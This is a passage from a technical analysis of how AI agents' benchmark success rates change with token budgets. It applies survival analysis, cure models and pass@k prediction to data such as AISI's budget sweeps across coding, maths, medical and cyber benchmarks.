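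Other curves fit as well or better. A straight line in log tokens, rising 6.5 points per tenfold increase, has a root-mean-square error of 1.6 points across the nine scores, compared with 2.2 for an exponential with the published rate constant. The line predicts about 19% at 24,000 tokens, while the exponential stays near 15%. Halving the rate constant moves the exponential's limit to 22% and raises its error to 2.7 points, about what sampling error alone would produce. The scores show that more reasoning helped over this range, but they don't locate a ceiling.

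The true curve might even turn down. When Huang and colleagues removed the limit on reasoning, the agent succeeded on only 6% of instances. Chance could explain most of the difference from 14%. Still, success can fall at a larger budget when an evaluator launches new runs at each budget, and none of the four functions can turn down after rising over the tested range.

### Censored runs

A score of 30% at 10 million tokens counts the other 70% of runs as failures. Survival analysis, which studies the time until an event, can instead treat those runs as censored, meaning that they ended before the event was observed. Here the event is the agent's first success, and tokens take the place of time.

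The standard tool is the Kaplan-Meier estimate. Let dⱼ be the number of runs that succeed at token count tⱼ, and nⱼ the number still going just before it. The estimated share of runs still unsolved at t tokens is the product

U(t) = ∏ (1 − dⱼ / nⱼ)

over all the successes up to t. Suppose an evaluator starts ten runs with a cap of 10 million tokens, and an outage cuts three of them off at 2 million. Successes come at 1, 3 and 6 million tokens, when ten, six and five runs are still going. The unsolved share is then 9/10 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 60%, so the estimated success rate is 40%. Counting the interrupted runs as failures would give 30%, and leaving them out would give 43%.

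If every unsuccessful run continues to the same cap, the Kaplan-Meier estimate is the same as the ordinary budget curve. Unlike that curve, it can combine runs with different caps, but it cannot extend past the largest one. It assumes that interrupted runs were as likely to succeed later as the runs that continued. This is reasonable for runs stopped by an outage, but not for runs that ended with a wrong answer, because those can no longer succeed.

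Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, therefore treat correct and incorrect answers as competing events and censor only the responses that reach the token cap. They tested ten versions of open models on 2,787 competition maths problems, with ten responses to each problem and a cap of 4,096 output tokens. On one problem, a model found the right answer after 1,478 tokens in one response, gave a wrong answer after 3,032 in another, and was still testing small primes when it reached the cap in a third.

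The weaker models failed mostly by giving wrong answers, while several of the stronger ones failed more often by running out of tokens. A higher cap could help only with the unfinished responses. This difference matters for a forecast, but the pass rate counts both kinds of failure the same way. Jiang and colleagues model only budgets up to the cap, so they do not estimate how many unfinished responses would have succeeded with more tokens.

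That share can be small. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in which one model reached its token limit in about 81% of its failed runs on a set of security tasks, yet much larger budgets barely raised its success rate.

Early stopping can also flatten a curve. Zheng and colleagues split the slope of a score-against-time curve into the share of runs still working and the progress those runs make. On their research-engineering tasks, 28% of the late flattening came from runs ending. A limit fitted to that curve would partly reflect how soon the agents stopped.

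### The never-solved fraction as a cure fraction

Medical statisticians have long dealt with a similar problem. Some patients relapse after treatment and others never do, but a study that ends after five years cannot directly distinguish a cured patient from one who will relapse in the sixth. A mixture cure model describes the share of patients who have not yet relapsed as

U(t) = u + (1 − u)(1 − F(t))

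where u is the cured share and F(t) the share of the other patients who have relapsed by time t. For agents, u is the never-solved fraction, and the formula is the earlier equation S(t) = (1 − u) F(t) written for the unsolved runs. A run that never succeeds corresponds to a cured patient.

Without further assumptions, the data give only an upper bound on u. If 30% of runs have succeeded by the cap, u could be 70%, meaning that no other run would ever succeed. It could also be zero, meaning that all the other runs just need more tokens. For any u from zero to 70%, setting F(t) = S(t) / (1 − u) up to the cap reproduces the observed curve exactly. Choosing a formula for F gives a single value of u, but that value depends on the formula, as it did with the three curves.

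In the 1990s, Maller and Zhou worked out when the data alone are enough to reveal a ceiling. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) explains that the final level of the Kaplan-Meier curve gives a consistent estimate of the cured fraction only if follow-up is sufficient. The longest possible follow-up must be at least as long as the longest time an uncured patient could take to relapse. For agents, the token cap must be at least the number of tokens the slowest eventual success would need.

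In practice, follow-up only has to last until almost all of the eventual events have occurred. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) addresses how much longer a study should run. In the earlier example, the sigmoid with L at 40% reaches 95% of its eventual successes at about 480 million tokens, and the one with L at 100% does so at about 3.5 trillion, so the follow-up needed to find the limit depends on the limit itself.

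Whether a fitted curve can reveal a ceiling also depends on how steep the curve is. If b = 5, which is plausible for a single task given the steep curves that Jorgensen and colleagues found, 95% of eventual successes occur by 1.8 times the midpoint budget m. A cap of ten times m would then be ample, and enough runs would give a good estimate of u. On a benchmark curve with b = 0.48, reaching the same 95% takes 480 times m. A ceiling is therefore much easier to establish for one task than for a benchmark with a wide range of difficulty, unless the agent has a second, much slower way to solve the task that the runs never reached.

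A long stretch without successes before the cap is the main sign of sufficient follow-up. Maller and Zhou based their first test on the gap between the last observed event and the end of the study. Kwa and colleagues describe such plateaus, which for most of their models began far below the token limits. But *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that judging a plateau by eye can overestimate the cured share, which for an agent would mean reporting too low a ceiling. A later formal test by Maller and Zhou can also mislead, since its false-positive rate in the simulations of *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (2023) was well above the nominal level, especially with longer follow-up.

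Comparisons may still be possible when follow-up is short. For a related cure model, *Flexible estimation in cure survival models using Bayesian P-splines* (2013) proves that the data can identify how patient characteristics affect the chance of cure even when they cannot identify the chance itself. This holds only if the characteristics that affect cure are separate from those that affect the timing of relapse. That condition is hard to meet with agents, since a better tool would probably both speed up success and make more tasks solvable.

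Agent evaluators have begun to use censoring, but apparently not cure models or tests of follow-up. Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, count the interactions an agent needs to succeed, and set the count to infinity if it never would. They use censored runs to predict an upper bound on this count for each task before the agent starts, but do not estimate how many of the counts are infinite. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) plots Kaplan-Meier curves up to a limit of 20 steps, but the event it tracks is a type of failure, the first time an agent makes a claim that ends the episode.

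### Predicting many attempts from few

Separate attempts are easier to study than long runs because each takes little compute and researchers can make thousands of them. They can substitute for a long run if the task has a constant chance of success per token. In that case, the chance that two runs of 5 million tokens both fail equals the chance that one run of 10 million tokens fails. An evaluator can check whether this holds within the tested range. If pairs of short runs both fail more often than single long runs do, the long runs are gaining something that a restart would lose.

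The idea comes from a result about task length in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026). One run per task cannot separate a change in an agent's failure rate during a task from differences between tasks, but repeated runs can, given some assumptions. The same algebra applies to tokens. A sigmoid with L = 100% and b no greater than 1 could come entirely from tasks that each have a constant chance of success per token. The benchmark curve would then flatten only because the tasks still unsolved are the hardest ones.

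Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tested how well a few attempts predict the result of many. Pass@k, or coverage, is the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts. They used records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems from three sources: competitive programming, mathematics and prompts designed to draw harmful answers. They fitted each prediction method to a small part of the records, then compared its predictions for up to 1,000 attempts per problem with results from the full set.

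The most common method fits a straight line to the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k. It performed poorly and sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. One reason is that the estimates for different k come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated. The estimates also differ in precision. Budget curves computed from a single set of runs have the same problem, and an ordinary least-squares fit will misstate the uncertainty of the limits it estimates for them.

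More fundamentally, early attempts can hide a component of the failure rate that shrinks slowly. Suppose the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 0.8 k^(−1) + 0.1 k^(−0.1). It falls from 90% after one attempt to 16% after ten. A power law through those two points predicts that 0.5% will remain after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure is 5%. The first term accounts for most of the early drop, so the fit misses the slower second term, which makes up nearly all of that 5%.

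Kazdan and colleagues instead model how the success rate per attempt, p, varies between problems. They assume a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1). They choose α and β to make the observed numbers of successes as likely as possible. The prediction is then

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. This came closest to the true values across models and datasets. The earlier method of Schaeffer and colleagues also used a beta distribution, but it sorted the estimated success rates into bins before fitting and gave predictions that were consistently too low at large k. The new method also directs more attempts to the problems with the fewest successes so far. That clearly helped on synthetic data, though the real datasets were too limited to isolate its benefit.

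Jiang and colleagues' results show how much the variation between problems matters. At a cap of 512 tokens, the actual pass@10 was 51%. Putting their predicted success rate for each problem directly into 1 − (1 − p)^10 gave an estimate of 90%, while using a beta distribution around each prediction gave 52%. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) similarly finds that a mixture of beta distributions is the most accurate method when k is larger than the number of trials, with average errors of about 3 points or less on three benchmarks. When k is no larger than the number of trials, direct counting is better.

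These tests support extrapolation over one or two powers of ten for independent attempts, but they provide little evidence about a ceiling. Kazdan and colleagues assume that every problem has a success rate strictly between 0 and 1, so their predicted pass@k always approaches 100% as k grows. Even 10,000 attempts per problem are too few to measure success rates much below one in 10,000. The method also does not cover agents that learn from feedback on earlier attempts, which is how most long runs work.

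### Very slow climbs

Some would object that searching for a true ceiling is misguided. Brown and colleagues' argument about unlimited sampling implies that an agent that can keep guessing until a checker accepts its answer will eventually solve almost any task whose solution it can write down. The fraction of tasks never solved would then be close to zero on almost every benchmark, and every apparent plateau would be a very slow climb. McFadyen and colleagues used a limited form of this arrangement, in which the agent could submit up to 999 answers and learn after each whether it was correct.

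The data often cannot refute this. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) measured the share of problems still unsolved after up to 32 attempts, and fitted the sum of a fast-falling component and a slow one:

E(R) = π g^R + (1 − π) h^R

where R is the number of attempts, π is the weight of the fast component, and g and h are the failure rates per attempt of the fast and slow components. If h is exactly 1, then 1 − π is a true never-solved fraction. If h is 0.999, the curve eventually falls to zero, but after 32 attempts the slow component has shrunk by only 3%. The paper cautions that its results do not establish convergence beyond the tested range. Between 16 and 32 attempts, the unsolved share changed by 3 points on average, but in one of the 320 conditions it changed by 32.

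Few decisions depend on unlimited budgets, even though the objection is right about unlimited guessing. Suppose 40% of tasks are solvable at ordinary budgets and each of the rest takes a trillion tokens on average, with a constant chance of success per token. At 1 billion tokens, the success rate would be only 0.06 percentage points higher than under a strict 40% ceiling. A company deciding whether to deploy the agent, or a government assessing what a criminal could do with it, can ignore that difference. They need to know the highest success rate a user could reach with a budget that user can afford. McFadyen and colleagues point out that this rate differs between actors, since results at high budgets show what a well-funded group could achieve and results at low budgets show what almost anyone could.

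Such a bound can be enough even when the limit itself is unknown. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives an example in a theoretical comparison between taking many samples and letting one agent think for longer. The samples' failure rate and the correlation between them put an upper bound on the failure rate that would remain with unlimited samples, though they don't determine its exact value. If this bound is below the failure rate that remains with unlimited thinking, taking more samples is the better choice for large budgets.

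The safest upper bound on an agent's success rate comes from testing at the largest token budget that matters. If 36 of 100 independent runs succeed at 100 million tokens, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate at that budget is about 44%, whichever curve is correct. If the evaluator can only test smaller budgets, the bound depends on an assumption about how the agent would perform beyond them. Suppose none of 100 runs on one task succeeds within 10 million tokens. The success rate per run is then probably below 3%, which would give ten such runs at most a 26% chance of producing at least one success. That 26% limit also applies to a single run of 100 million tokens only if the chance of success per token does not increase as the run goes on. An agent that has to complete many stages before it can succeed would violate that assumption, because it can fail every 10-million-token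 run and still succeed in most runs of 100 million.

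## Budget sweeps across benchmarks

Testing agents at large budgets gives firmer evidence than extending a fitted curve. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI tested agents on seven benchmarks with caps of 5 to 100 million tokens. Some scores were still rising at the cap, while others had leveled off long before it. Several of the plateaus depended on the rules for submitting, stopping and grading as well as on the models.

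### One protocol for seven benchmarks

The main experiment used three successive models each from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted every task in five benchmarks ten times, half with feedback and half without, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs. For two cybersecurity benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues reused earlier AISI data, which had five runs per task, all with feedback. The models in that data overlap with those in the main experiment and include Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

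| Benchmark | Work | Tasks | Cap per run (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repairs | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 100 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Academic questions | 100 | 5 million |
| Cyber CTFs | Short hacking challenges | 71 | 50 million |
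| The Last Ones | One simulated network attack in 32 steps | 1 | 100 million |

In the main experiment, every run used the same harness and compaction rule. After each submission, the harness prompted the agent to refine its answer or try something different. With feedback, the harness also reported whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. Without feedback, the harness reported only that it had saved the answer. A run also ended if a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent.

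The limit on reasoning within a single model call stayed at 16,000 tokens throughout, so a larger budget let an agent take more steps but not reason longer at any one step.

### Small gains and steep slopes

McFadyen and colleagues estimated what ordinary evaluations miss by comparing each score at the cap with the score at a typical published budget. That budget was hard to find because 69% of the 61 sources they checked gave no token limit. The TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro leaderboards limit time or turns instead, so the team measured how many tokens its own runs had used when they reached those limits.

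| Benchmark | Typical budget | Cap | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

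The last column, which is not in the paper, makes the rows comparable by dividing each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets. The ratio is approximate for the two question-answering benchmarks because their published limits count only output tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues say that TerminalBench has little headroom beyond typical budgets, but they also list it among the benchmarks that were still rising at the cap. The conversion shows why both are true. The cap was only 1.4 times the typical budget, so a gain of 1.3 points is a steep slope. At that rate, a budget of 100 million tokens would add another 9 points, but nobody ran the agents that far.

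The small gain also depends on which published limit counts as typical. TerminalBench sets a separate time limit for each task, and 7.3 million tokens corresponds to the longest, 3.3 hours. The median limit is 15 minutes, and agents used about 930,000 tokens in the first ten minutes. In its summary of the research, AISI starts from 1 million tokens and reports that raising the budget to 10 million improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. AISI does not specify whether this is a gain in percentage points or a relative increase. For a benchmark that ends at 66%, as TerminalBench did on average, the score at 1 million tokens would be about 41% if the gain is in percentage points and 53% if it is relative. Either gain is at least ten times the 1.3 points in the table.

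The ± figures match standard deviations across the twelve combinations of model and feedback condition. They measure how much the gains varied between models but don't include the uncertainty from having few tasks. That uncertainty is largest for FrontierMath, where each of the 12 tasks is worth 8.3 points and the average gain is about one and a half tasks. The newer models may also have seen some of these public problems in training.

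### Which curves flattened

McFadyen and colleagues applied their threshold of 1 point per tenfold increase in budget to the last doubling. By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the Cyber CTFs at 50 million. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

The other benchmarks gave mixed results. On FrontierMath, scores for the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, flattened early, while those for the later models generally kept improving, though this difference was weaker without feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six models' scores flattened between 64,000 and 5 million tokens, and only Opus 4.6's was still rising. SWE-Bench Pro had no clear pattern. Opus 4.5 was above the threshold only without feedback, and Opus 4.6 only with it.

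The average slope in the table cannot replace the slope at the cap. Humanity's Last Exam averaged 6 points per tenfold increase in budget over almost two powers of ten, but its growth had mostly stopped by the end. TerminalBench gained far fewer points in total but was still improving at the cap.

The rule is also stricter on some benchmarks than on others. Each FrontierMath curve averages 60 runs of one model in one condition, so a single run that first succeeds after 5 million tokens adds 1.7 points, or 5.5 points per tenfold increase in tokens. The curve counts as flat only if no run first succeeded that late. On SWE-Bench Pro, two late successes are needed to cross the threshold, so Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could easily have landed on opposite sides of it by chance.

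A plateau can also have opposite causes. On The Last Ones, Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the oldest and newest of the five models tested, both stopped improving as the token budget grew. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

### How the runs ended

Recording how each run ended can reveal a ceiling without curve fitting. Runs with feedback ended when the agent succeeded, repeated itself or reached the token cap. Only the runs that reached the cap could have gone differently with a higher one.

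| Benchmark, with feedback | Solved | Ended by repetition | Reached the cap | Highest possible score with a larger cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% | 69% |
| FrontierMath | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% | 70% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% | 54% |

The last column adds the runs that reached the cap to those that succeeded. If the agents would have behaved the same way up to the old cap under a higher one, no budget could have raised the average SWE-Bench Pro score of these runs above 69%. This is a ceiling for the models under this protocol, calculated by counting how the runs ended, without choosing a function to fit to the scores.

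The plateau is not a ceiling on what the models could do under other rules. The repetition rule ended 31% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs, and some of those agents might have found the repair if the harness had made them continue. McFadyen and colleagues think models usually settle on an answer after a few distinct attempts. Zheng and colleagues' research-engineering agents are a reason for caution, because those that worked past the point where others stopped kept improving.

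Without feedback, repetition ended more than 90% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench, where 34.5% of runs reached the cap. A larger cap could therefore help most on TerminalBench, which is consistent with its steep slope.

### How feedback and retries move a plateau

Letting agents submit more than once raised success on all five main benchmarks, from a gain of 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On three of the benchmarks, agents got 90% of this benefit within three or four submissions. They needed 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. On TerminalBench, they needed 5 with feedback and 14 without, probably because an agent that knows its answer is wrong tries a different approach sooner.

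Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. Opus 4 plateaued before 5 million tokens without feedback but was still improving at that budget with it, as Opus 4.6 was in both conditions. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where resubmission added 16 points with feedback and 13 without, and the other three benchmarks showed no clear difference. An agent can get this kind of feedback if it has a test suite or a proof checker. For an open-ended expert question, usually nobody can immediately tell the agent whether its answer is right, so the curve without feedback is more realistic.

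*FC-SWE* (2026) tested checked retries more fully, allowing a coding agent up to eleven attempts at each of 500 tasks. It ran the benchmark's tests after each attempt and retried only the tasks that were still unsolved.

| Attempts allowed | Average tokens per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 million | 27.9% |
| 2 | 4.1 million | 36.3% |
| 3 | 5.6 million | 42.9% |
| 5 | 8.2 million | 50.7% |
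| 8 | 11.6 million | 58.0% |
| 11 | 14.5 million | 61.1% |

The score rises nearly linearly with the logarithm of tokens, gaining about 40 points per tenfold increase over the first three attempts and 44 over the remaining eight. Plotted against the number of attempts, it seems to level off, since the second attempt added 8.4 points and the eleventh only 0.6. An evaluator who allowed one attempt would have reported 28%, and a higher token cap would not have raised that figure if the agent had already submitted its answer and stopped.

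Splitting the budget between separate runs can also raise a score that has plateaued within a single run. The clearest case is HealthBench, where one run gained almost nothing after 16,000 tokens, but dividing the same total budget among ten runs added 28 points.

### Graders that limit or inflate a score

The HealthBench comparison is less impressive than it looks. McFadyen and colleagues turned graded answers into successes and failures by counting a run as successful if its best score was above 0.38, the median of all runs, which is why single runs have a 50% success rate. GPT-4o-mini's grades were also noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.24 around the agreed score of two stronger models.

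McFadyen and colleagues argue that this noise cancels out because scores are too high as often as they are too low. That would be true of an average, but here a task counts as passed if the best of ten runs passes, and the best run tends to be one that the grader overrated. Suppose every answer to a question deserves 0.30. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, each answer has a 37% chance of scoring above 0.38, and there is a 99% chance that at least one of ten will. The errors were partly tied to particular questions, which weakens this effect, but some of the 28-point gain could still come from grading errors.

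Grading errors can also create an apparent ceiling. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o-mini as grader rejected 22 of 184 answers that both stronger models accepted. Nearly all of its errors fell on 3 of the 20 questions in the check. An agent could answer such a question correctly in every run and never receive credit, so the question would look beyond the model's ability. If the harness gave feedback, it would tell the agent that its correct answer was wrong and prompt it to look for another.

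SWE-Bench Pro has a larger problem of this kind. OpenAI audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and estimates that about 30% are broken. Some of the broken tasks have tests that reject working repairs for lacking details the instructions never mention, and others have tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes.

The SWE-Bench Pro curves levelled off at about 69%, which is close to the share of sound tasks, but this does not necessarily mean that the agents had solved everything solvable. OpenAI reports a best public score of 80.3%, and at least ten points of that must have come from tasks it considers broken, so the broken tasks do not strictly limit scores to 70%. They still make the plateau hard to interpret, because a failure on one of them may have nothing to do with the model or the budget.

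### What newer models change

A newer model can raise a plateau by solving more tasks (reach) or by solving them more consistently (reliability). Using fewer tokens per success (efficiency) only makes the curve level off at a smaller token budget. The table converts McFadyen and colleagues' regression estimates into the change from the oldest model to the newest for a task of average difficulty.

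| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | No clear change |
| Cyber CTFs | +49 points | +22 points | 75% fewer |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | No clear change | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | 19% fewer |

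On FrontierMath, the Cyber CTFs and TerminalBench, the gains in reach came mostly on the harder tasks. Efficiency is trickier to compare, because a newer model also solves difficult tasks that take more tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues kept only the tasks that every model had solved, the saving on the Cyber CTFs fell from 75% to 60%. FrontierMath had only four such tasks, too few for the comparison.

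Measured reach depends partly on reliability. The Cyber CTFs had five runs per task, and reach requires two successes. A model that succeeds in 20% of its runs at a task has a 26% chance of solving it at least twice, and one that succeeds in 40% has a 66% chance. A model that only became more reliable would therefore also appear to reach more tasks. For the same reason, a task outside a model's measured reach may still be one the model can solve at some budget.

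The appendices describe whole curves without fitting a function to them, so the study does not estimate a ceiling. They compare models by final score (the score at the cap), the budget at which success first passes 5%, and the average slope from there until the curve flattens or reaches the cap. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, the newer model had the higher final score in 14 of the 15 possible pairs and the steeper slope in 12. On HealthBench, it had the higher final score in only 8, about what chance would give. Newer models tended to start succeeding at smaller budgets on every benchmark.

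Because of the steeper slopes, a small budget can hide part of the difference between an old model and a new one. AISI also found longer time horizons when it allowed more tokens.

### Late successes and their cost

The cyber results build on tests that AISI and Irregular published in March 2026. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. They compared models released before November 2025 with models released that month. Both sets of models did better with larger budgets, but the newer models gained more. About 8% of AISI's tasks had no solution within 10 million tokens but at least one by 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have counted all of these as never solved.

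AISI's runs were fairly cheap even at the 50-million-token cap, averaging about $10 and never exceeding $60. Most of the expense comes from repeating many tasks several times. AISI warns that its samples are large enough to establish the trend but too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that the plateaus could move with more runs. It also could not measure how much of the improvement came from the harness rather than the models.

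AISI and Irregular use cost per success, which includes the cost of failed runs, to decide when a larger budget stops being worthwhile. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives two examples from its own cyber challenges.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
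| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Successful runs are cheaper because they stop at the goal, while failed ones often continue to the limit. In the network challenge, failures account for almost all of the $965. If every success came within the first $15, stopping each run there would cut the cost per success to $361 or less. But a rate of 4.16% could be one success in 24 runs or two in 48, and those are too few successes to know how late one might come.

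Irregular proposed the measure because a low success rate can still be dangerous. An attacker who can try repeatedly at little risk may be willing to pay $224 for one success. When no run has solved a task, the measure can't be computed, so Irregular recommends reporting how much the evaluator spent before giving up. Failing to solve a task after spending $10,000 is much better evidence of a limit than giving up after $2.

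On difficult tasks, the number of tokens used per success falls and then rises as the budget grows. Its lowest point is a sensible place to stop if the aim is to save money, but it does not mark a plateau. Suppose 100 runs each have a cap of 10 million tokens. Forty succeed after an average of 4 million, and the rest use the whole budget, so the runs use 19 million tokens per success. Doubling the cap lets six more succeed, at an average of 15 million tokens each. Tokens used per success rise to 29 million, but the success rate also rises from 40% to 46%, equivalent to 20 percentage points per tenfold increase in the cap.

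### Tokens used and tokens allowed

Several studies of coding agents seem to contradict these results, finding that runs with more tokens do no better. *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng et al., 2026) tested agents on 500 programming tasks that go beyond repairing one project, such as adapting a program to a new version of a library it depends on. Across systems, average scores rose with token use at first and then flattened or declined, and many of the systems that used the most tokens scored no higher than others that used fewer. Chen and colleagues conclude that longer runs do not reliably improve results, and they suspect that many of the extra tokens went on repeated exploration and failed repairs.

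Each point in their plot is a different combination of model and harness, so the plot doesn't show how any one system's score changes with its budget. Suppose one model scores 45% with 2 million tokens and a weaker one scores 40% with 4 million. The trend between them slopes downward even if both would gain 5 points from a doubled budget. Measuring the effect of budget would require changing each system's budget while keeping everything else the same. Two of the harnesses also stopped agents after 200 turns, so some runs may have ended before the extra tokens could help.

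Comparing runs of one model on different tasks has a similar flaw, since hard tasks take more tokens and fail more often. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) found that the choice of problem accounted for 73 to 97% of the variation in token use, depending on the model. A plot of success against tokens used would then mostly compare easy problems with hard ones.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models four runs at each of 500 software issues. They ranked each model's four runs on an issue by token use, so the model and the issue were the same within each comparison. Success rose slightly from the run with the fewest tokens to the next and then levelled off. The high-token runs involved many more repeated views and edits of the same files.

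Even this comparison does not show what a larger budget would do, because the number of tokens a run uses depends partly on how well it goes. Suppose an agent either finds the repair after 2 million tokens and stops, or misses it and keeps searching until a cap of 6 million. The runs that use fewer tokens all succeed and the runs that use more all fail, yet a cap of 1 million would make every run fail. In Bai and colleagues' data, models generally used more tokens on the 100 issues that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), which reviews such studies, likewise reports that failed attempts use more tokens than successful ones. It adds that agents sometimes keep generating after they have a working solution, which adds tokens to a successful run without making success more likely.

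In a proper sweep, the evaluator sets the cap and applies each value to the same tasks. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) did this with much shorter answers. Raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers, which the lower cap had cut off, and harmed none. In a separate test with 1,319 questions, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 improved none and made one worse. Average use rose by only 2.9 tokens because nearly every answer had ended before reaching the lower cap. A plot of accuracy against tokens used would show these two settings at nearly the same point, although one cap was four times the other.

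## Time horizons measured at more than one budget

Evaluators compute a time horizon from success rates, so a token cap that lowers success also shortens the horizon. The cap lowers success most on the longest tasks, where the model runs out of tokens first, and success on those tasks determines how far the horizon can extend. Measuring one model's horizon at several budgets therefore helps to show how much of its difficulty with long tasks comes from running out of tokens.

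### How a cap shortens a horizon

Suppose an agent with enough tokens succeeds in 90% of its runs on tasks of any length. Suppose also that token needs follow a lognormal distribution, with the median task needing 1 million tokens per hour of human time and about two-thirds of tasks falling within a factor of three of that. The agent would then have these success rates under two token caps.

| Human time for the task | Cap of 2.5 million tokens | Cap of 50 million tokens |
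|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 72% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 30% | 89% |
| 16 hours | 4% | 77% |
| 64 hours | 0% | 37% |

The agent's ability does not depend on task length, but the middle column makes it look unable to handle long tasks. Its 50% horizon there is 2.1 hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes. Under the larger cap, these rise to 43 hours and 13 hours, twenty times as long. A constant chance of a fatal mistake per hour of work would produce a similar decline in the middle column, but the larger cap would then change little.

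A cap also affects comparisons between models. If a new model needs half as many tokens for the same work, its horizon in this example doubles at either cap, even if it can do nothing that its predecessor could not. Real models differ enough in token use for this to matter. On the same software issues, Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per run than GPT-5. On AISI's short hacking challenges, the newest model that McFadyen and colleagues studied used 75% fewer output tokens per success than the oldest. If its total token use fell by the same proportion, and the tokens a task needs are proportional to the time it takes a human, that saving alone could quadruple a horizon limited by a cap.

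### The tokens a task needs

AISI estimated how token needs grow with task length by using the successful run with the fewest tokens for each task. The data cover 211 of METR's software tasks, run by 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and 78 of AISI's cyber tasks, run by 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. The fitted power law has the exponent of 0.7 to 1.0 mentioned earlier. Because the pattern holds even for the runs with the fewest tokens, AISI infers that the work itself requires a minimum number of tokens and that waste accounts for only part of the tokens used. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

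AISI illustrates the law by saying that a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These figures imply a larger exponent than the fitted one. From a minute to an hour, human time grows 60-fold and tokens about 1,000-fold, which gives an exponent of log 1,000 / log 60, or 1.7. Even if "thousands" means almost 10,000 and "millions" means just 1 million, the exponent is 1.1.

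One possible explanation is that the fitted exponent describes human time as a power of tokens. Tokens would then grow as human time to the power 1.0 to 1.4, which is closer to the illustration. AISI's text more naturally means the opposite, with tokens as a power of human time. AISI listed the detailed analysis as forthcoming when it published the figures, so both readings remain open.

The illustration also conflicts with results from AISI's cyber suite. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the six longest tasks take experts 8 to 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six in every run with no more than 2.5 million tokens. That is at most about 300,000 tokens per hour of expert time. The figure of "millions" of tokens for an hour-long task may describe software work or a typical run, but it cannot be a minimum for these cyber tasks.

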